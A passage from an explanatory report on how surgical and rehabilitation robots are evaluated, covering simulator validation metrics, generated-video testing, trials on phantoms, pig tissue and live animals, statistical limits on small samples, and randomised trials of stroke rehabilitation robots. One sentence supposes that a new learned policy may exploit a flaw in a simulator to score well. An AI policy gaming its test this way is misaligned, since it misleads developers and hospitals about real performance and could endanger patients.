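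The scoring is pass or fail within a set number of steps, with no measure of force or tissue damage. The simulator also simplifies grasping by attaching the object to the gripper when the gripper's position and movement meet certain conditions. Sun and colleagues based these conditions on observations of real robots, because their simulator handles contact with soft objects poorly. But a success doesn't show that a real gripper would keep hold of the gauze. The researchers haven't run the same models on a real robot, so it isn't clear whether the ranking would be the same there.

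### How to check that a simulated score predicts a real one

The usual check on a simulator is the correlation between policies' simulated and real success rates. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) gives two reasons this can mislead. If all the policies perform about equally well, a few lucky trials can change the correlation a lot. A simulator can also rank every policy correctly and still get a lower correlation because the relationship between simulated and real success rates isn't linear.

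Comparing only the rankings has a different weakness. Swapping two nearly equal policies counts as much as swapping a good one and a bad one. Li and colleagues therefore weight each ranking mistake by the real difference between the two policies:

ranking error = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ|, counting only pairs that the simulator puts in the wrong order

N is the number of policies and Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i. The formula takes the worst ranking mistake involving each policy, then averages these over all policies. A perfect ranking scores 0.

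Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real trials. If one simulator swaps the last two, the worst mistake is 5 points for each of them and zero for the first policy, so the ranking error, which is the average of the three, is about 0.03. If another simulator swaps the first two, the ranking error is 0.20. Both simulators rank one pair incorrectly, but the second could lead a developer to choose a policy with a real success rate 30 points lower.

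Neither measure would detect a simulator that adds 20 points to every score. A developer also needs the average bias, which is the simulated success rate minus the real one. The bias matters most when a hospital wants to know whether a robot is good enough, not just which of two robots is better.

A simulator that passes these checks once may fail them later. Li and colleagues found a strong correlation between real results and SIMPLER, their set of simulated tasks with ordinary objects. *A Practical Recipe Towards Improving Sim-and-Real Correlation for VLA Evaluation* (2026) then compared SIMPLER and two other simulators with 1,115 real trials, using five newer policies on nine tasks. SIMPLER had the lowest average correlation, 0.40, and the best simulator reached 0.79. Each combination of policy, task and condition had only five real trials, so some of the disagreement may be noise. *Reading,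 Writing, Sharing, and Interacting with the World through Video* (2026) suggests another reason: a simulator tuned on familiar policies may give inaccurate results for a new one that gets into unfamiliar situations or exploits a flaw in the simulator. A buyer should therefore ask which policies a developer used to validate a simulator, and how closely they resemble the one for sale.

### Generated video in place of physical trials

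Zbinden and colleagues applied all three checks to Cosmos-Surg-dVRK, which tests surgical policies on generated video. Each test starts from the first camera image of a real trial, and the policy acts in the generated video until the trial ends. Another program then uses the video to label the attempt a success or a failure.

The researchers used three policies, each in a half-trained and a fully trained version, on four stitching tasks. They ran ten real trials for each combination, or 240 in total, and generated three videos from each starting image. The correlation between generated and real success rates was 0.76, and the average ranking error was 0.10. Success rates were 15 points higher in the generated videos than on the real robot. Some videos showed a needle snapping into a gripper that was not lined up with it.

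Much of this optimistic bias comes from the training data. When the researchers trained the video model only on successful attempts, the bias rose from 14 to 33 points, based on human judgments of the videos. *ProWorld* (2026) reports a similar effect outside medicine, where adding recordings of failures reduced the overestimates for policies that rarely succeed.

The correlation of 0.76 is probably less impressive than it looks because it combines four tasks. If some tasks are easier than others both on video and in reality, this alone raises the correlation. Within single tasks, the correlation ranged from 0.64 to 0.73, but each figure comes from only six versions of the policies, too few to rule out chance. The real success rates are also imprecise, since each comes from only ten trials. For comparison, *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) tested a video model for general-purpose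 robots on 90 sessions for each of six policies and found a correlation of 0.98.

Zbinden and colleagues also tested one policy on three steps of gallbladder removal, using pig organs. It succeeded in 7 of 9 real trials and 8 of 9 generated ones. This is weak evidence that the simulator predicts real performance, because a video model that always showed success would have scored 9 of 9, only one trial further from the real result. A test with a single policy also can't show whether the simulator ranks policies correctly.

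For now, the method seems useful for discarding weak policies before trials on the robot. Zbinden and colleagues still regard real trials as essential for the final check. Each new version of the simulator also needs validating. NVIDIA's faster successor had a ranking error of 0.23, more than twice the older version's, and underestimated success by 12 points on average. Its correlation for needle handovers was negative, compared with 0.66 for the older version. NVIDIA says the faster version can't yet replace the older one for testing fine two-handed work.

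### Shared data without a shared test

Open-H-Embodiment addresses the shortage of data. Nelson and colleagues collected 780 hours of video with matching records of the robots' movements, from more than 50 institutions and 20 kinds of robot. The largest earlier public dataset of surgical robot movements had about 20 hours, all from one kind of robot. But one company, CMR Surgical, supplied 489 of the 780 hours, all from procedures with its Versius robot. The researchers mention force recordings in only one contribution, so a policy can't learn much from the data about how hard to press.

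The researchers used the dataset to train GR00T-H, a surgical vision-language-action model, then tested it on the SutureBot stitch. It completed 5 of 20 attempts, while three other models completed none. They ran GR00T-H and two of the others on each arrangement of the pad, needle and robot before moving to the next, and tested the fourth model in a separate session. This is a better comparison than one between published scores. But researchers from NVIDIA and Johns Hopkins University helped create the dataset, the model and the stitching test, so a repeat by an outside laboratory would be more convincing.

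A shared dataset gives developers the same examples to learn from, but even a large one doesn't settle how to test policies fairly on real hardware. *UMI-Bench 1.0* (2026) makes this point about general-purpose robots. Two hospitals could both train robots on Open-H-Embodiment, test them on different pads with different time limits, and get percentages that nobody can compare. Recordings can't serve as the test either, because they show only what happened after the surgeon's movement. Testing a policy that moves differently requires a real or simulated patient that responds.

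A robot's result also depends on how it is scored. GR00T-H averaged 64% success on pork belly when each of the 29 steps of a stitch was tested separately. If the steps were independent, a robot with that average would complete all 29 in fewer than one attempt in 100,000. A laboratory that reported only whole stitches would score the same robot at zero. Nelson and colleagues report both kinds of score, for different tests, and say that neither is close to what reliable autonomous surgery would need.

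### What each benchmark covers

A hospital can use these benchmarks to rule out some robots, but it would need to combine several to cover even the physical risks, and none measures whether patients benefit.

| Benchmark | Contact force | Moving people | Real hardware | Patient outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot bathing | Yes, against reduced pain limits | Only limbs that move when pushed | Only to calibrate the simulated body | No |
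| HospitalBench | No, since no chore involves touching a patient | Yes, staff and visitors on fixed schedules | No | No |
| SurgVLA-Bench | No | No | No | No |
| SutureBot | No | No | Yes, on a practice pad | No |
| Cosmos-Surg-dVRK | No | No | Only to check the generated results | No |

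## Testing on phantoms, animal tissue and live animals

Developers usually test a surgical robot with learned software on increasingly realistic substitutes before it operates on its first few patients. They start with phantoms, then move on to ex vivo tissue (often organs from slaughtered animals), and then to anaesthetised live animals.

| Stage | What it adds | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
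| Phantom | Real instruments, cameras, friction and delays | Real tissue, and differences between bodies |
| Ex vivo tissue | Soft, wet organs that tear and that differ from one another | Blood flow, breathing and recovery |
| Live animal | Bleeding, breathing and the chance to see later harm | Human anatomy and disease |
| First patients | Human anatomy, illness and scars from earlier operations | Enough cases to measure rare failures |

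Whether smoke appears depends more on the instrument than on the stage of testing. A robot that cuts by burning tissue produces smoke, which can cloud the camera's view.

### From the phantom to a living body

A phantom is cheap and easy to reset, but a policy can become too specialised to it. In *SurgVIL*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained policies for two tasks on the research version of the da Vinci, picking up a needle and cutting a clipped duct or artery beside the gallbladder. They tested each policy 20 times in each of three settings, one with a phantom and two with animal tissue. Doubling the number of phantom demonstrations from 500 to 1,000 slightly improved needle pick-up on the phantom but made it worse on animal tissue.

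Policies trained only on phantoms often misjudged depth or approached the wrong tube, which could lead to cutting the wrong duct in a patient. Chen and colleagues added surgical videos to the training data, using software to estimate how the instruments had moved. This raised cutting success by 42 percentage points on gallbladders with the usual anatomy and by 23 points on those where the duct and artery were in reversed positions or still partly covered by other tissue.

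Good results on removed organs may not carry over to live animals either. In *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction*, Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) trained a robot to grasp the piece of bowel that a surgeon points to and hold it taut. They trained the policy only on a phantom, where it succeeded in 17 of 20 trials, and it then succeeded in 12 of 15 on removed pig bowel. They also tried it in live pigs. They show two successful attempts but give no success rate, and they report that poor depth perception caused failed grasps.

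A living body also moves. *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* describes how a surgeon used a remotely controlled humanoid to remove the gallbladders of two live pigs. A keyhole instrument has to pivot at the point where it enters the body, and the pigs' breathing and a slight drift of the robot's base kept shifting that point. The team positioned or recalibrated the robot eight times in the first operation and four times in the second. During the second operation, the team used suction and electrocautery to deal with a bile leak and bleeding from the liver. A person controlled the instruments throughout, so the study doesn't show whether a policy could handle the same events.

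*Applications of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Surgical Robotics* reviewed 220 studies published up to March 2026 and found no report of a reinforcement-learning policy operating autonomously on a living person.

### Clipping and cutting on eight pig organs

The best-known result on animal tissue comes from a system built by Johns Hopkins University and its partners. *SRT-H* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the system did one part of gallbladder removal, a sequence of 17 steps in which a da Vinci robot grips the gallbladder, clips the duct and the artery, and cuts them. It succeeded on all eight of the pig gallbladders used in the test, none of which it had trained on.

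SRT-H has two levels. *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary by DeepLearning.AI, describes how they work together:

1. Every three seconds, a high-level policy takes the five latest images from the surgical camera.
2. It outputs an instruction for the next step, a yes-or-no flag for whether the robot needs to correct something, and a corrective instruction.
3. If the flag is on, the corrective instruction goes to a low-level policy. Otherwise the ordinary instruction does.
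4. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the surgical camera and two cameras on the robot's wrists, and outputs about two seconds of movement.

A corrective instruction is a short phrase such as "move the left gripper closer to me". According to the *SRT-H* project page, demonstrators taught these corrections by deliberately putting the robot into bad positions, such as a missed grasp, and recording how to recover. This is similar to the recovery demonstrations for the retractor robot, but on real tissue. The training data consisted of about 17 hours of recordings from 34 pig gallbladders.

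The robot corrected itself about six times per operation, according to ZME Science's *AI-powered surgical robot performed a full operation with zero help from humans*. In one case the clip applier reached for both tubes at once, and the high-level policy redirected it to one of them. In tests, the policy's flag was right 95% of the time, but it chose the right corrective instruction only 70% of the time. A wrong correction need not ruin the operation, since another instruction follows three seconds later, but a cut through the wrong tube can't be undone.

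ZME Science's headline overstates the result in two ways. People loaded new clips and changed SRT-H's tools while it paused, which a nurse normally does. SRT-H also did only a short part of the operation. It did not attempt to detach the gallbladder from the liver, a step that took more than half of the surgeon's time at the controls in the two live pigs that the humanoid operated on.

In a preliminary comparison, SRT-H was nearly 41% slower than an expert surgeon, although it moved its instruments less, and more smoothly. The researchers had altered the instruments to make the movements without clipping or cutting anything, so the robot and the surgeon could work on the same organs.

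The removed organs did not bleed or move with breathing. The team did stain some tissue with red dye to imitate blood, and the robot still performed well. This shows that the policy can handle a change of colour, but it doesn't test continued bleeding, which can hide the duct.

There seems to have been no live-animal trial of SRT-H as of December 2026. Zbinden and colleagues used a later, single-camera version, again on removed pig tissue. An older robot, STAR, operated on the intestines of four live pigs in 2022, but it needed specially marked tissue and followed a fixed plan, as Cosmos' *Watch robot perform gallbladder surgery in pig* notes.

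### How much eight successes can show

Eight successes in eight trials sound like a failure rate of zero, but a fairly unreliable robot could also produce them by luck. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For n = 8, this gives p = 31%. A robot that failed in nearly a third of operations would still have a 5% chance of succeeding eight times in a row. The 31% is a one-sided limit, which suits the question of how often the robot might fail. A two-sided 95% interval, which most papers use, extends to 37%.

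Counting steps instead of procedures doesn't change the limit on the failure rate for the whole procedure. The 17 steps on each of eight organs make 136 successes, so by the same formula the failure rate per step could be at most 2.2%. A robot that fails in 2.2% of steps has a 31% chance of failing at least once in a 17-step procedure, the same limit as before.

The formula can also be turned round to find how many trials a developer needs.

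| To show a failure rate below | Trials needed with no failure | Trials needed with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 46 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 1% | 299 | 473 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | about 4,740 |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate approximates the middle column, so a rate of 1% requires about 300 trials. The developer has to choose the number of trials in advance, because testing until the results look good gives a limit that is too low.

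For an error as serious as cutting the wrong duct, even 1% may be too high, but 300 operations on live animals would be very expensive and hard to justify ethically. Developers therefore have to run most of their trials on phantoms and removed organs, where they can find rare software and motor failures at lower cost, and use a small number of live animals to look for problems that only a living body can cause. Tests on so few animals can reveal common problems but can't rule out rare ones.

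### An endoscope in pig windpipes

Ng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran 562 trials in *EndoRSI*, more than most studies. Their robot steers a motorised endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera at its tip, through an opening. After each round of tests, an AI coding agent analysed the results and rewrote the robot's policy. People decided what could run on the robot and could stop it at any moment.

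The first strategy combined two skills learned from existing data to line the endoscope's tip up with the opening and then advance it. The strategy looked reasonable when the agent replayed recorded data through it, but it failed in all 16 attempts on the real robot. The endoscope lunged forward, typically within 0.15 seconds, and the operator pressed the emergency stop every time. The recorded data contained no such lunges because they arose when the combined policy acted on the results of its own actions.

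The agent then developed a different policy, whose four successive versions succeeded in 2, 8, 14 and 17 of 21 attempts at a 10 mm hole in a silicone phantom. From the third version onwards, the training included failed attempts, which the agent had relabelled to teach the robot when to stop advancing. A comparison policy that learned only from its own successes never succeeded in more than 3 of 21 attempts. Several other things also changed between versions, such as the wording of the instructions, so training on failed attempts may not explain the whole improvement.

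The team next tested the fourth version in two groups of three pig windpipes, without training it further. In the second group, it succeeded in 16 of 21 attempts, while the other autonomous policies succeeded in 2 to 7. An experienced operator and a novice, steering the same endoscope by remote control, each succeeded in all 21.

The policy did about as well in tissue as on the phantom, but this doesn't mean it is ready for harder conditions. A more realistic test can be easier in some respects. Ng and colleagues suggest that the windpipe, which narrows gradually, may have guided the tip towards the opening, which a flat sheet of silicone couldn't do. An attempt also counted as a success if the tip reached the far end without an emergency stop, so the tip could have scraped the wall on the way in a successful attempt.

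### Why repeated trials count for less than their number

If the 21 windpipe attempts were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the success rate would run from about 55% to 89%. But they came from three windpipes, with seven attempts in each. If one windpipe happens to be wide and straight, all seven attempts in it are likely to go well, and the last few add little information. A standard formula estimates how many independent trials a set of repeated trials is worth:

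effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of attempts, m is the number on each organ, and ρ measures how similar the results on the same organ are, from 0 (no more alike than results on different organs) to 1 (identical). The 21 attempts would count as about 7.5 independent ones if ρ were 0.3, and as three if ρ were 1.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that trials share. All the tissue in the endoscope study came from one market stall in Hong Kong, so the pigs may have been of similar age and size. Trials on a single day share the lighting, the camera's calibration and the people in the room. Trials on a single robot share its worn cables, and Chen and colleagues list their use of one robot as a limitation. The guidewire policy's 200 phantom runs were an extreme case, because they all used a copy of one patient's arteries. More runs would have given a more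 precise success rate for that patient but almost no information about other patients.

Shared conditions distort a comparison between policies less, because they affect every policy. The fourth version of the endoscope policy beat the other autonomous policies in all six windpipes. If all the policies had been equally good, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 8,000, ignoring ties. The study is therefore good evidence that this policy is better than the others, but much weaker evidence that it succeeds 76% of the time.

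For a fixed budget, a developer will usually learn more about reliability from one attempt on each of 20 organs than from 20 attempts on one. Kim and colleagues' use of eight gallbladders, for example, gave more information about reliability than eight attempts on a single gallbladder would have. Spreading the trials over several days, robots and suppliers would also help, as would publishing the results for each organ separately.

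### Removing the appendix in live rabbits

In *From Instrument-Mounted Demonstrations to In-Vivo Execution*, Yee, Oh and colleagues (2026) tested a learned policy in live rabbits. They attached small sensors to a surgeon's ordinary keyhole instruments and recorded 849 demonstrations of appendix removal in four rabbits. The policy, trained on these recordings, then controlled two robot arms in four other rabbits. The cutting instrument used electrosurgery, which divides tissue with an electric current. An earlier team had also tested learned policies in a live animal, but only for assisting tasks such as holding tissue back, and without electrosurgery.

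The policy completed its part in three of the four rabbits. It took between 15 and 34 seconds to grasp the appendix, lift it, bring in the second instrument and cut. In the fourth rabbit, the surgeon handed over control while the left arm was near the limits of its joints. The controller, a separate program that enforces those limits, stopped the arm before the policy could act, and the team finished by hand. All four rabbits survived the following week with no visible abnormality.

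The policy needs the current phase of the operation as an input, and software was supposed to identify it from the video. In earlier tests on rabbit cadavers, that software typically jumped to the final phase within about ten seconds, so the surgeon chose each phase by pressing a key during the live operations. In the live rabbits, the software's output matched the surgeon's choice only 25% of the time.

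Cadavers were less useful as a source of training data. Training a policy on cadaver data first reduced prediction errors when the team used only a quarter of the live recordings, but made little difference with half or all of them. Yee and colleagues conclude that a policy for live tissue must be trained on data from live tissue. If this holds for other operations, developers will need live recordings much earlier than the usual order of tests would provide them.

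This is an important first result, but the sample is very small. Each rabbit had one attempt, all on the same day. If the fourth rabbit is excluded because the policy never acted, three successes in three attempts are compatible with a failure rate of up to 63%. Counting that rabbit as a failure raises the limit to 75%. The policy also did not decide when to move on to the cut, which may be the most important decision in the procedure.

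### Counting emergency stops and human help

These studies differ in what they count as a failure.

| Study | Stops and pauses | Human help that did not count against the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Ng and colleagues, endoscope | Every emergency stop or manual takeover was a failure | Resetting the equipment between attempts |
| Chen and colleagues, needle and cutting | A stop to prevent likely tissue damage, or after 40 seconds, was a failure | Moving the tissue between rounds |
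| Yee and colleagues, rabbits | The controller's stop counted as an incomplete operation | Placing the instruments and choosing each phase |
| Kim and colleagues, gallbladder | No interventions reported | Loading clips and changing tools |
| Mazza and colleagues, bowel | Three reviewers judged only the final image | Pointing to the bowel and holding the other end |
| *In vivo feasibility study of humanoid robots in surgery* | Pauses reported by length, not as failures | Placing the clips by hand |

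Ng and colleagues' rule of counting emergency stops as failures is probably the best default, because a stop may protect the patient but somebody still has to finish the operation. All 16 attempts with their first strategy ended in an emergency stop, so leaving out stopped attempts would have left that strategy with no recorded failures.

Yee and colleagues attribute the fourth rabbit's result to the controller, not the policy. Reporting the cause of a stop separately helps engineers decide what to fix. A hospital would buy the arms, controller and policy together, so the result that matters to it is three out of four.

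Planned help, such as loading clips, doesn't have to count as a failure, but developers should say who provides it and how long it takes. Unplanned help should count as a failure to work autonomously, even if the operation ends well. In the rabbit study, the surgeon's choice of phase falls between the two, since it was planned, but only because the software couldn't make it.

Studies should also count harm separately. A robot can damage tissue while completing the task, and reviewers who look only at the final image may miss the injury. It can also stop early and leave the tissue untouched. A single success rate doesn't distinguish these cases, so it would be more informative to report how many attempts the robot finished, how many stopped early, and how many damaged tissue, whether or not the robot finished.

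Researchers should set these rules before the first trial, when they can't yet know which rules would make the robot look better. The humanoid team did this for one outcome, the switch to conventional surgery. They agreed to switch if the pig became unstable, if the surgeon could not see or reach well enough to continue safely, or if the robot's technical limits made it unsafe to finish. Neither operation met these criteria, although in both, people had to clip the duct by hand because no clip applier fitted the robot.

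## Showing that patients benefit: trials of rehabilitation robots

A robot can make every movement correctly and still leave the patient no better off than ordinary treatment would. Robots running learned surgical policies have operated on too few living subjects to show how often this happens, but rehabilitation robots have been studied for much longer. Researchers have compared them with ordinary therapy since at least the early 2000s, often in randomised trials, which assign treatments by chance. Most of the robots in these trials follow programmed rules or a therapist's settings, so few are embodied AI robots. Robots with learned software would also have to be compared with ordinary therapy to show that patients benefit.

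### How the machines help people move

*Combining Upper Limb Robotic Rehabilitation with Other Therapeutic Approaches after Stroke* describes two main designs for arm-training robots. An exoskeleton runs along the arm and drives each joint separately. An end-effector robot guides only the far end of the limb, and the joints follow. The MIT-Manus, an end-effector robot, has modules for the shoulder and elbow, the wrist and the hand. It adjusts its help to what the patient can do, so if someone starts to reach but can't finish, it helps move the arm the rest of the way.

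Powered exoskeletons for walking strap onto the legs. In *Efficacy of Wearable Exoskeleton for Gait Recovery in Patients With Stroke*, Chang, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested one with motors at the hips and knees and force sensors under the feet. A physiotherapist started each patient on maximum assistance and gradually reduced it. Other walking machines use an end-effector design, such as the Lexo, which moves the patient's feet on motorised footplates while a harness takes part of their weight.

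The argument for rehabilitation robots is that recovery takes a lot of practice, and a motor can keep lifting a patient's heavy, weak leg at every step after a therapist would be too tired to continue.

### The RATULS trial of arm training

Rodgers, Bosomworth and colleagues (2019), in *Robot assisted training for the upper limb after stroke (RATULS)*, tested the MIT-Manus on a large scale. They recruited 770 people at four British centres between 2014 and 2018, all with moderate or severe loss of arm function after a stroke, and randomly assigned them to three groups:

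- robot training for 45 minutes, three times a week for 12 weeks, on top of usual care
- enhanced therapy for the same amount of time, also on top of usual care, in which patients practised everyday tasks with a therapist to reach goals of their own
- usual care alone

The main outcome came from the Action Research Arm Test, which scores from 0 to 57 how well a person can grasp, grip, pinch and make larger arm movements. A patient counted as a success if their score rose by a target amount in three months. The target ranged from 3 to 6 points and was lower for patients who started with less function.

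The success rate was 44% with the robot, 50% with enhanced therapy and 42% with usual care. None of the differences was statistically significant. The odds of success with the robot were 1.17 times those with usual care (confidence interval 0.70 to 1.96). If 42% of patients succeed with usual care, that interval corresponds to a success rate of roughly 34% to 59% with the robot. The trial therefore did not show a benefit, but a moderate one remains possible. Rodgers and colleagues designed the trial to detect a difference of 15 percentage points.

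Patients attended a median of 35 of the 36 robot training sessions, and their arms moved slightly better afterwards. They scored 2.79 points higher than the usual-care group on the Fugl-Meyer motor scale, which measures impairment from 0 to 66. This is less than the 4 to 5.25 points that would make a noticeable difference to a patient, and it did not make them better at using the arm. They also did slightly worse at daily activities than the patients who had enhanced therapy.

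Rodgers and colleagues suggest that the robot trained the wrong movements. Its programme included no gripping or pinching, and many daily tasks, such as making a sandwich, need both hands. Patients may also have had too little guidance on using their improved movement at home. In the enhanced therapy, patients practised daily tasks directly, including some that involved balance and standing up.

The trial had some weaknesses. In the usual-care group, 20% of patients dropped out, mostly because they were disappointed with their allocation, compared with 10% in each of the other groups. Half of all patients started with a score of 3 or less out of 57, and some probably had little chance of recovering with any therapy. The result also applies only to one machine and one training programme, so a robot that trained gripping might do better.

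### Newer evidence on arm training

Most of the newer evidence on arm robots comes from meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials. In *Robot-Assisted Therapy for Upper Limb Rehabilitation After Stroke*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 meta-analyses covering 310 separate studies. They conclude that robots improve arm movement more than conventional therapy does, but have no clear advantage in daily activities such as washing and dressing. The advantage in movement generally shrank or disappeared after 12 weeks.

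The table gives some pooled results from 2025 and 2026 for arms and legs. Several are in standard deviations, which let researchers combine trials that used different scales. The first three rows come from meta-analyses that Liu and colleagues summarise.

| Meta-analysis | What it measured | Difference in favour of the robot (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Boardsworth and colleagues, 2025, arm | Ability to use the arm | 0.14 standard deviations (0.02 to 0.26) |
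| | Daily activities | 0.04 standard deviations (−0.05 to 0.13) |
| Verola and colleagues, 2025, arm | Daily activities | 0.29 standard deviations (0.15 to 0.43) |
| *Effects of robotic-assisted upper extremity therapy for stroke patients*, 2026, arm | Arm impairment, out of 66 | 6.17 points (3.81 to 8.53) |
| Cochrane, 2025, walking | Odds of walking independently | 1.65 times as high (1.21 to 2.25) |
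| | Walking speed | 0.05 metres per second (0.02 to 0.08) |
| *Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Gait Training in Stroke Rehabilitation*, 2025, walking | Walking speed | 0.47 standard deviations (0.12 to 0.83) |
| | Balance, out of 56 | 4.58 points (3.03 to 6.13) |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2026, wearable exoskeletons | Walking independence, from 0 to 5 | 0.39 points (0.15 to 0.63) |
| | Balance, out of 56 | 1.66 points (0.52 to 2.81) |

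In RATULS, patients' scores on the 57-point arm test had a standard deviation of about 20 points. With that spread, Boardsworth and colleagues' effect of 0.14 standard deviations would be about 3 points, half the 6 points usually considered worthwhile.

*Effects of robotic-assisted upper extremity therapy for stroke patients* found a larger average gain of 6.17 points, which would be enough for a patient to notice. But results varied widely across the 30 trials, so the average is a poor guide to what any particular robot will do. People whose stroke was at least six months earlier gained 3.74 points, less than the 5.25 that matters for them. The scale also measures impairment, and in RATULS the robot improved only impairment, without making patients better at using the arm.

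It isn't clear how much the robot's physical help contributes to recovery. *Effect of robotic assistance on upper-limb sensorimotor recovery* reviewed 13 controlled studies that varied the assistance, for example by comparing help given only as needed with constant help. Only about a third found significantly greater improvement with the type of assistance being tested. The studies were small, with 13 to 74 participants each, and could have missed real differences.

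*Effects of Bilateral Robotic Arm Training in Stroke Patients* found that training both arms at once had no significant overall advantage over one-armed robot training or conventional rehabilitation. That comparison looked at recovery of arm movement, however, and two-armed training might still help with two-handed tasks.

### Newer evidence on walking

The evidence for walking machines is somewhat better. *Electromechanical-assisted training for walking after stroke* (2025), from the medical review organisation Cochrane, covers 101 trials with 4,224 people. Adding a machine to physiotherapy probably enables one more person to walk independently for every nine treated. It made little difference to walking speed and added only 11 metres to the distance people covered in six minutes.

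It is unclear whether the benefit lasts. At follow-up, the odds of walking independently were still 1.64 times as high, almost the same as at the end of training, but only eight trials measured this, and the confidence interval ran from 0.77 to 3.48. Cochrane's *Do electronic or robotic gait-training devices help people walk better*, a summary for the public, adds that many of the trials were small or of poor quality and may have exaggerated the benefits.

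Two newer trials gave both groups the same amount of therapy time. Chang and colleagues randomised 151 people in Korea and Malaysia who had recently had a stroke and could not walk without substantial help. One group had an hour of conventional walking training, five days a week for four weeks. The other group replaced half of each hour with training in an exoskeleton. On a scale from 0 to 5, walking ability improved by a median of 3.0 points with the exoskeleton and 2.5 without it, a difference that was not statistically significant. Three months later, 78% of the exoskeleton group and 75% of the conventional group could walk independently.

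This result is compatible with Cochrane's more favourable one. Chang and colleagues analysed only 127 people, so the true difference could be anywhere from about 13 points against the exoskeleton to 17 points in its favour. They designed the trial to detect only a very large effect. The exoskeleton group gained more leg strength, but this was the only significant difference among seven secondary outcomes, so it may be due to chance. Sixteen people left the exoskeleton group, eight of them because they wanted to stop. Eight left the other group, three of them for that reason.

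*Robot-assisted gait training in people with subacute and chronic stroke* (Stampfer-Kountchev, Mildner and colleagues, 2026) tested the Lexo robot on 100 people at an Austrian clinic and found no clear advantage in walking or daily activities. The walking scale may have been too coarse to show one, since the typical patient with a recent stroke started at 4 out of 5 and could improve by only one point. Patients who used the robot rated their health as more improved than the other patients did. They knew which treatment they were getting, so some of this may reflect enthusiasm for the machine, though feeling healthier is itself a benefit.

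Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of wearable lower-limb robotic exoskeleton–assisted gait training*, pooled 14 trials of wearable exoskeletons with 565 people. They found small gains in walking independence and balance, but none in walking speed or daily activities. They warn that the exoskeleton and comparison groups often trained differently in other ways, so the gains can't be credited to the exoskeleton itself. An earlier meta-analysis, *Effectiveness of Robot-Assisted Gait Training in Stroke Rehabilitation*, found a gain in balance nearly three times as large, which suggests that the measured benefit depends heavily on which trials and machines a review includes.

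Walking machines probably help some people walk independently sooner, and arm robots reduce impairment a little. The evidence is weak that either improves daily life more than the same amount of ordinary therapy.

### Why impaired patients are hard to simulate

A learned policy might assist movement better than fixed rules do, but it would need a realistic model of a patient to train on. People recovering from a stroke are much harder to model than healthy people. Many have spasticity, in which muscles tighten involuntarily and resist being stretched, especially quickly. If a robot moves a spastic leg too fast, it can create resistance that it must then overcome.

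Patients also get tired, so the right amount of help at the start of a session may be too little 20 minutes later. They compensate for weakness with other parts of the body, for example by hitching up a hip to swing a stiff leg forward. A robot that senses only the leg might treat this as the movement the patient wants and reinforce it. Pain, sleep, medication and recovery also change what a patient can do from day to day.

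Simulations have so far covered only some of the differences among real patients. In *Reinforcement Learning and Control of a Lower Extremity Exoskeleton for Squat Assistance*, the simulated wearer's muscles never contracted, and the researchers acknowledge that the forces from real users could vary substantially with weight and disability. *Robust walking control of a lower limb rehabilitation exoskeleton* modelled wearers with muscle weakness, flaccid paralysis and weakness on one side of the body, but tested its control policy only in simulation.

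Clinical trials leave out some of the hardest cases too. Chang and colleagues excluded people with marked spasticity in the affected leg. In the Austrian trial, therapists switched the Lexo to a passive mode, in which the machine does the stepping, when spasticity, pain or fatigue limited a patient's effort. A robot that worked without a therapist would have to detect and respond to these problems.

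### An exoskeleton controller trained wholly in simulation

In *Experiment-free exoskeleton assistance via learning in simulation*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2024) avoided the problem by starting with healthy users. Engineers usually tune an exoskeleton on each wearer, which can take hours. Luo and colleagues instead used reinforcement learning to train a policy in simulation, on a body with 208 muscles wearing a hip exoskeleton.

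They trained three neural networks together. One learned to imitate human movement from recordings of one person walking, running and climbing stairs for 10 seconds each. Another controlled the simulated muscles, and the third controlled the exoskeleton and was rewarded for reducing muscle effort. They also varied the simulated bodies so that the controller would work for different people. Training took eight hours on one graphics card.

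The team then ran the exoskeleton policy on a real device with no further training. The policy's only inputs were the angle and speed of each thigh, from one sensor per leg, and it updated the assistance 100 times a second. Compared with moving without the exoskeleton, eight able-bodied people used on average 24.3% less energy when walking, 13.1% less when running and 15.4% less when climbing stairs. According to Luo and colleagues, these were the largest savings yet reported for a portable hip exoskeleton.

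Ten other exoskeleton researchers, including Collins and De Groote, are not convinced. In *Experiment-free learning of exoskeleton assistance remains an unsolved problem*, they write that the result would be a major breakthrough if confirmed. Two of the original researchers are named as inventors on intellectual property related to the controller, and one of them co-founded a company in which he has a financial interest. These interests don't make the measurements wrong, but they are another reason to want an independent laboratory to repeat the work.

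*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning of Co-Adaptive Hip Exoskeleton Control* (2026) later tested a different simulation-trained policy on eight healthy adults walking on a treadmill. The benefit was smaller than in Luo and colleagues' study, and the difference from walking without assistance was not statistically significant. The team had limited the real motors to 12 newton metres, compared with 18 in simulation, partly because the device wobbled and shifted on the body in ways the simulation did not capture. The lower torque may explain the smaller benefit, so this isn't a direct test of Luo and colleagues' finding.

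There seem to be no published results from patients for either policy as of December 2026. Luo and colleagues say that theirs cannot be applied directly to people with impaired walking, whose movements differ too much from those of the simulated body. In 2024, the team was in the early stages of testing the method with older adults and people with conditions such as cerebral palsy, according to University of Michigan Robotics' *Simulation training improves performance in robotic exoskeletons*. Another group, Pruyn, Murray and colleagues, has since reported energy savings in patients using its own device, in *Portable hip exoskeleton improves walking economy for stroke survivors* (2026).

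Even a confirmed energy saving would not by itself show that patients benefit. Someone who tires after 50 metres might benefit a great deal, but someone whose main problem is falling might not. A trial would have to measure how far people walk in daily life, how often they fall, and whether they keep wearing the device.

### How payers use the evidence

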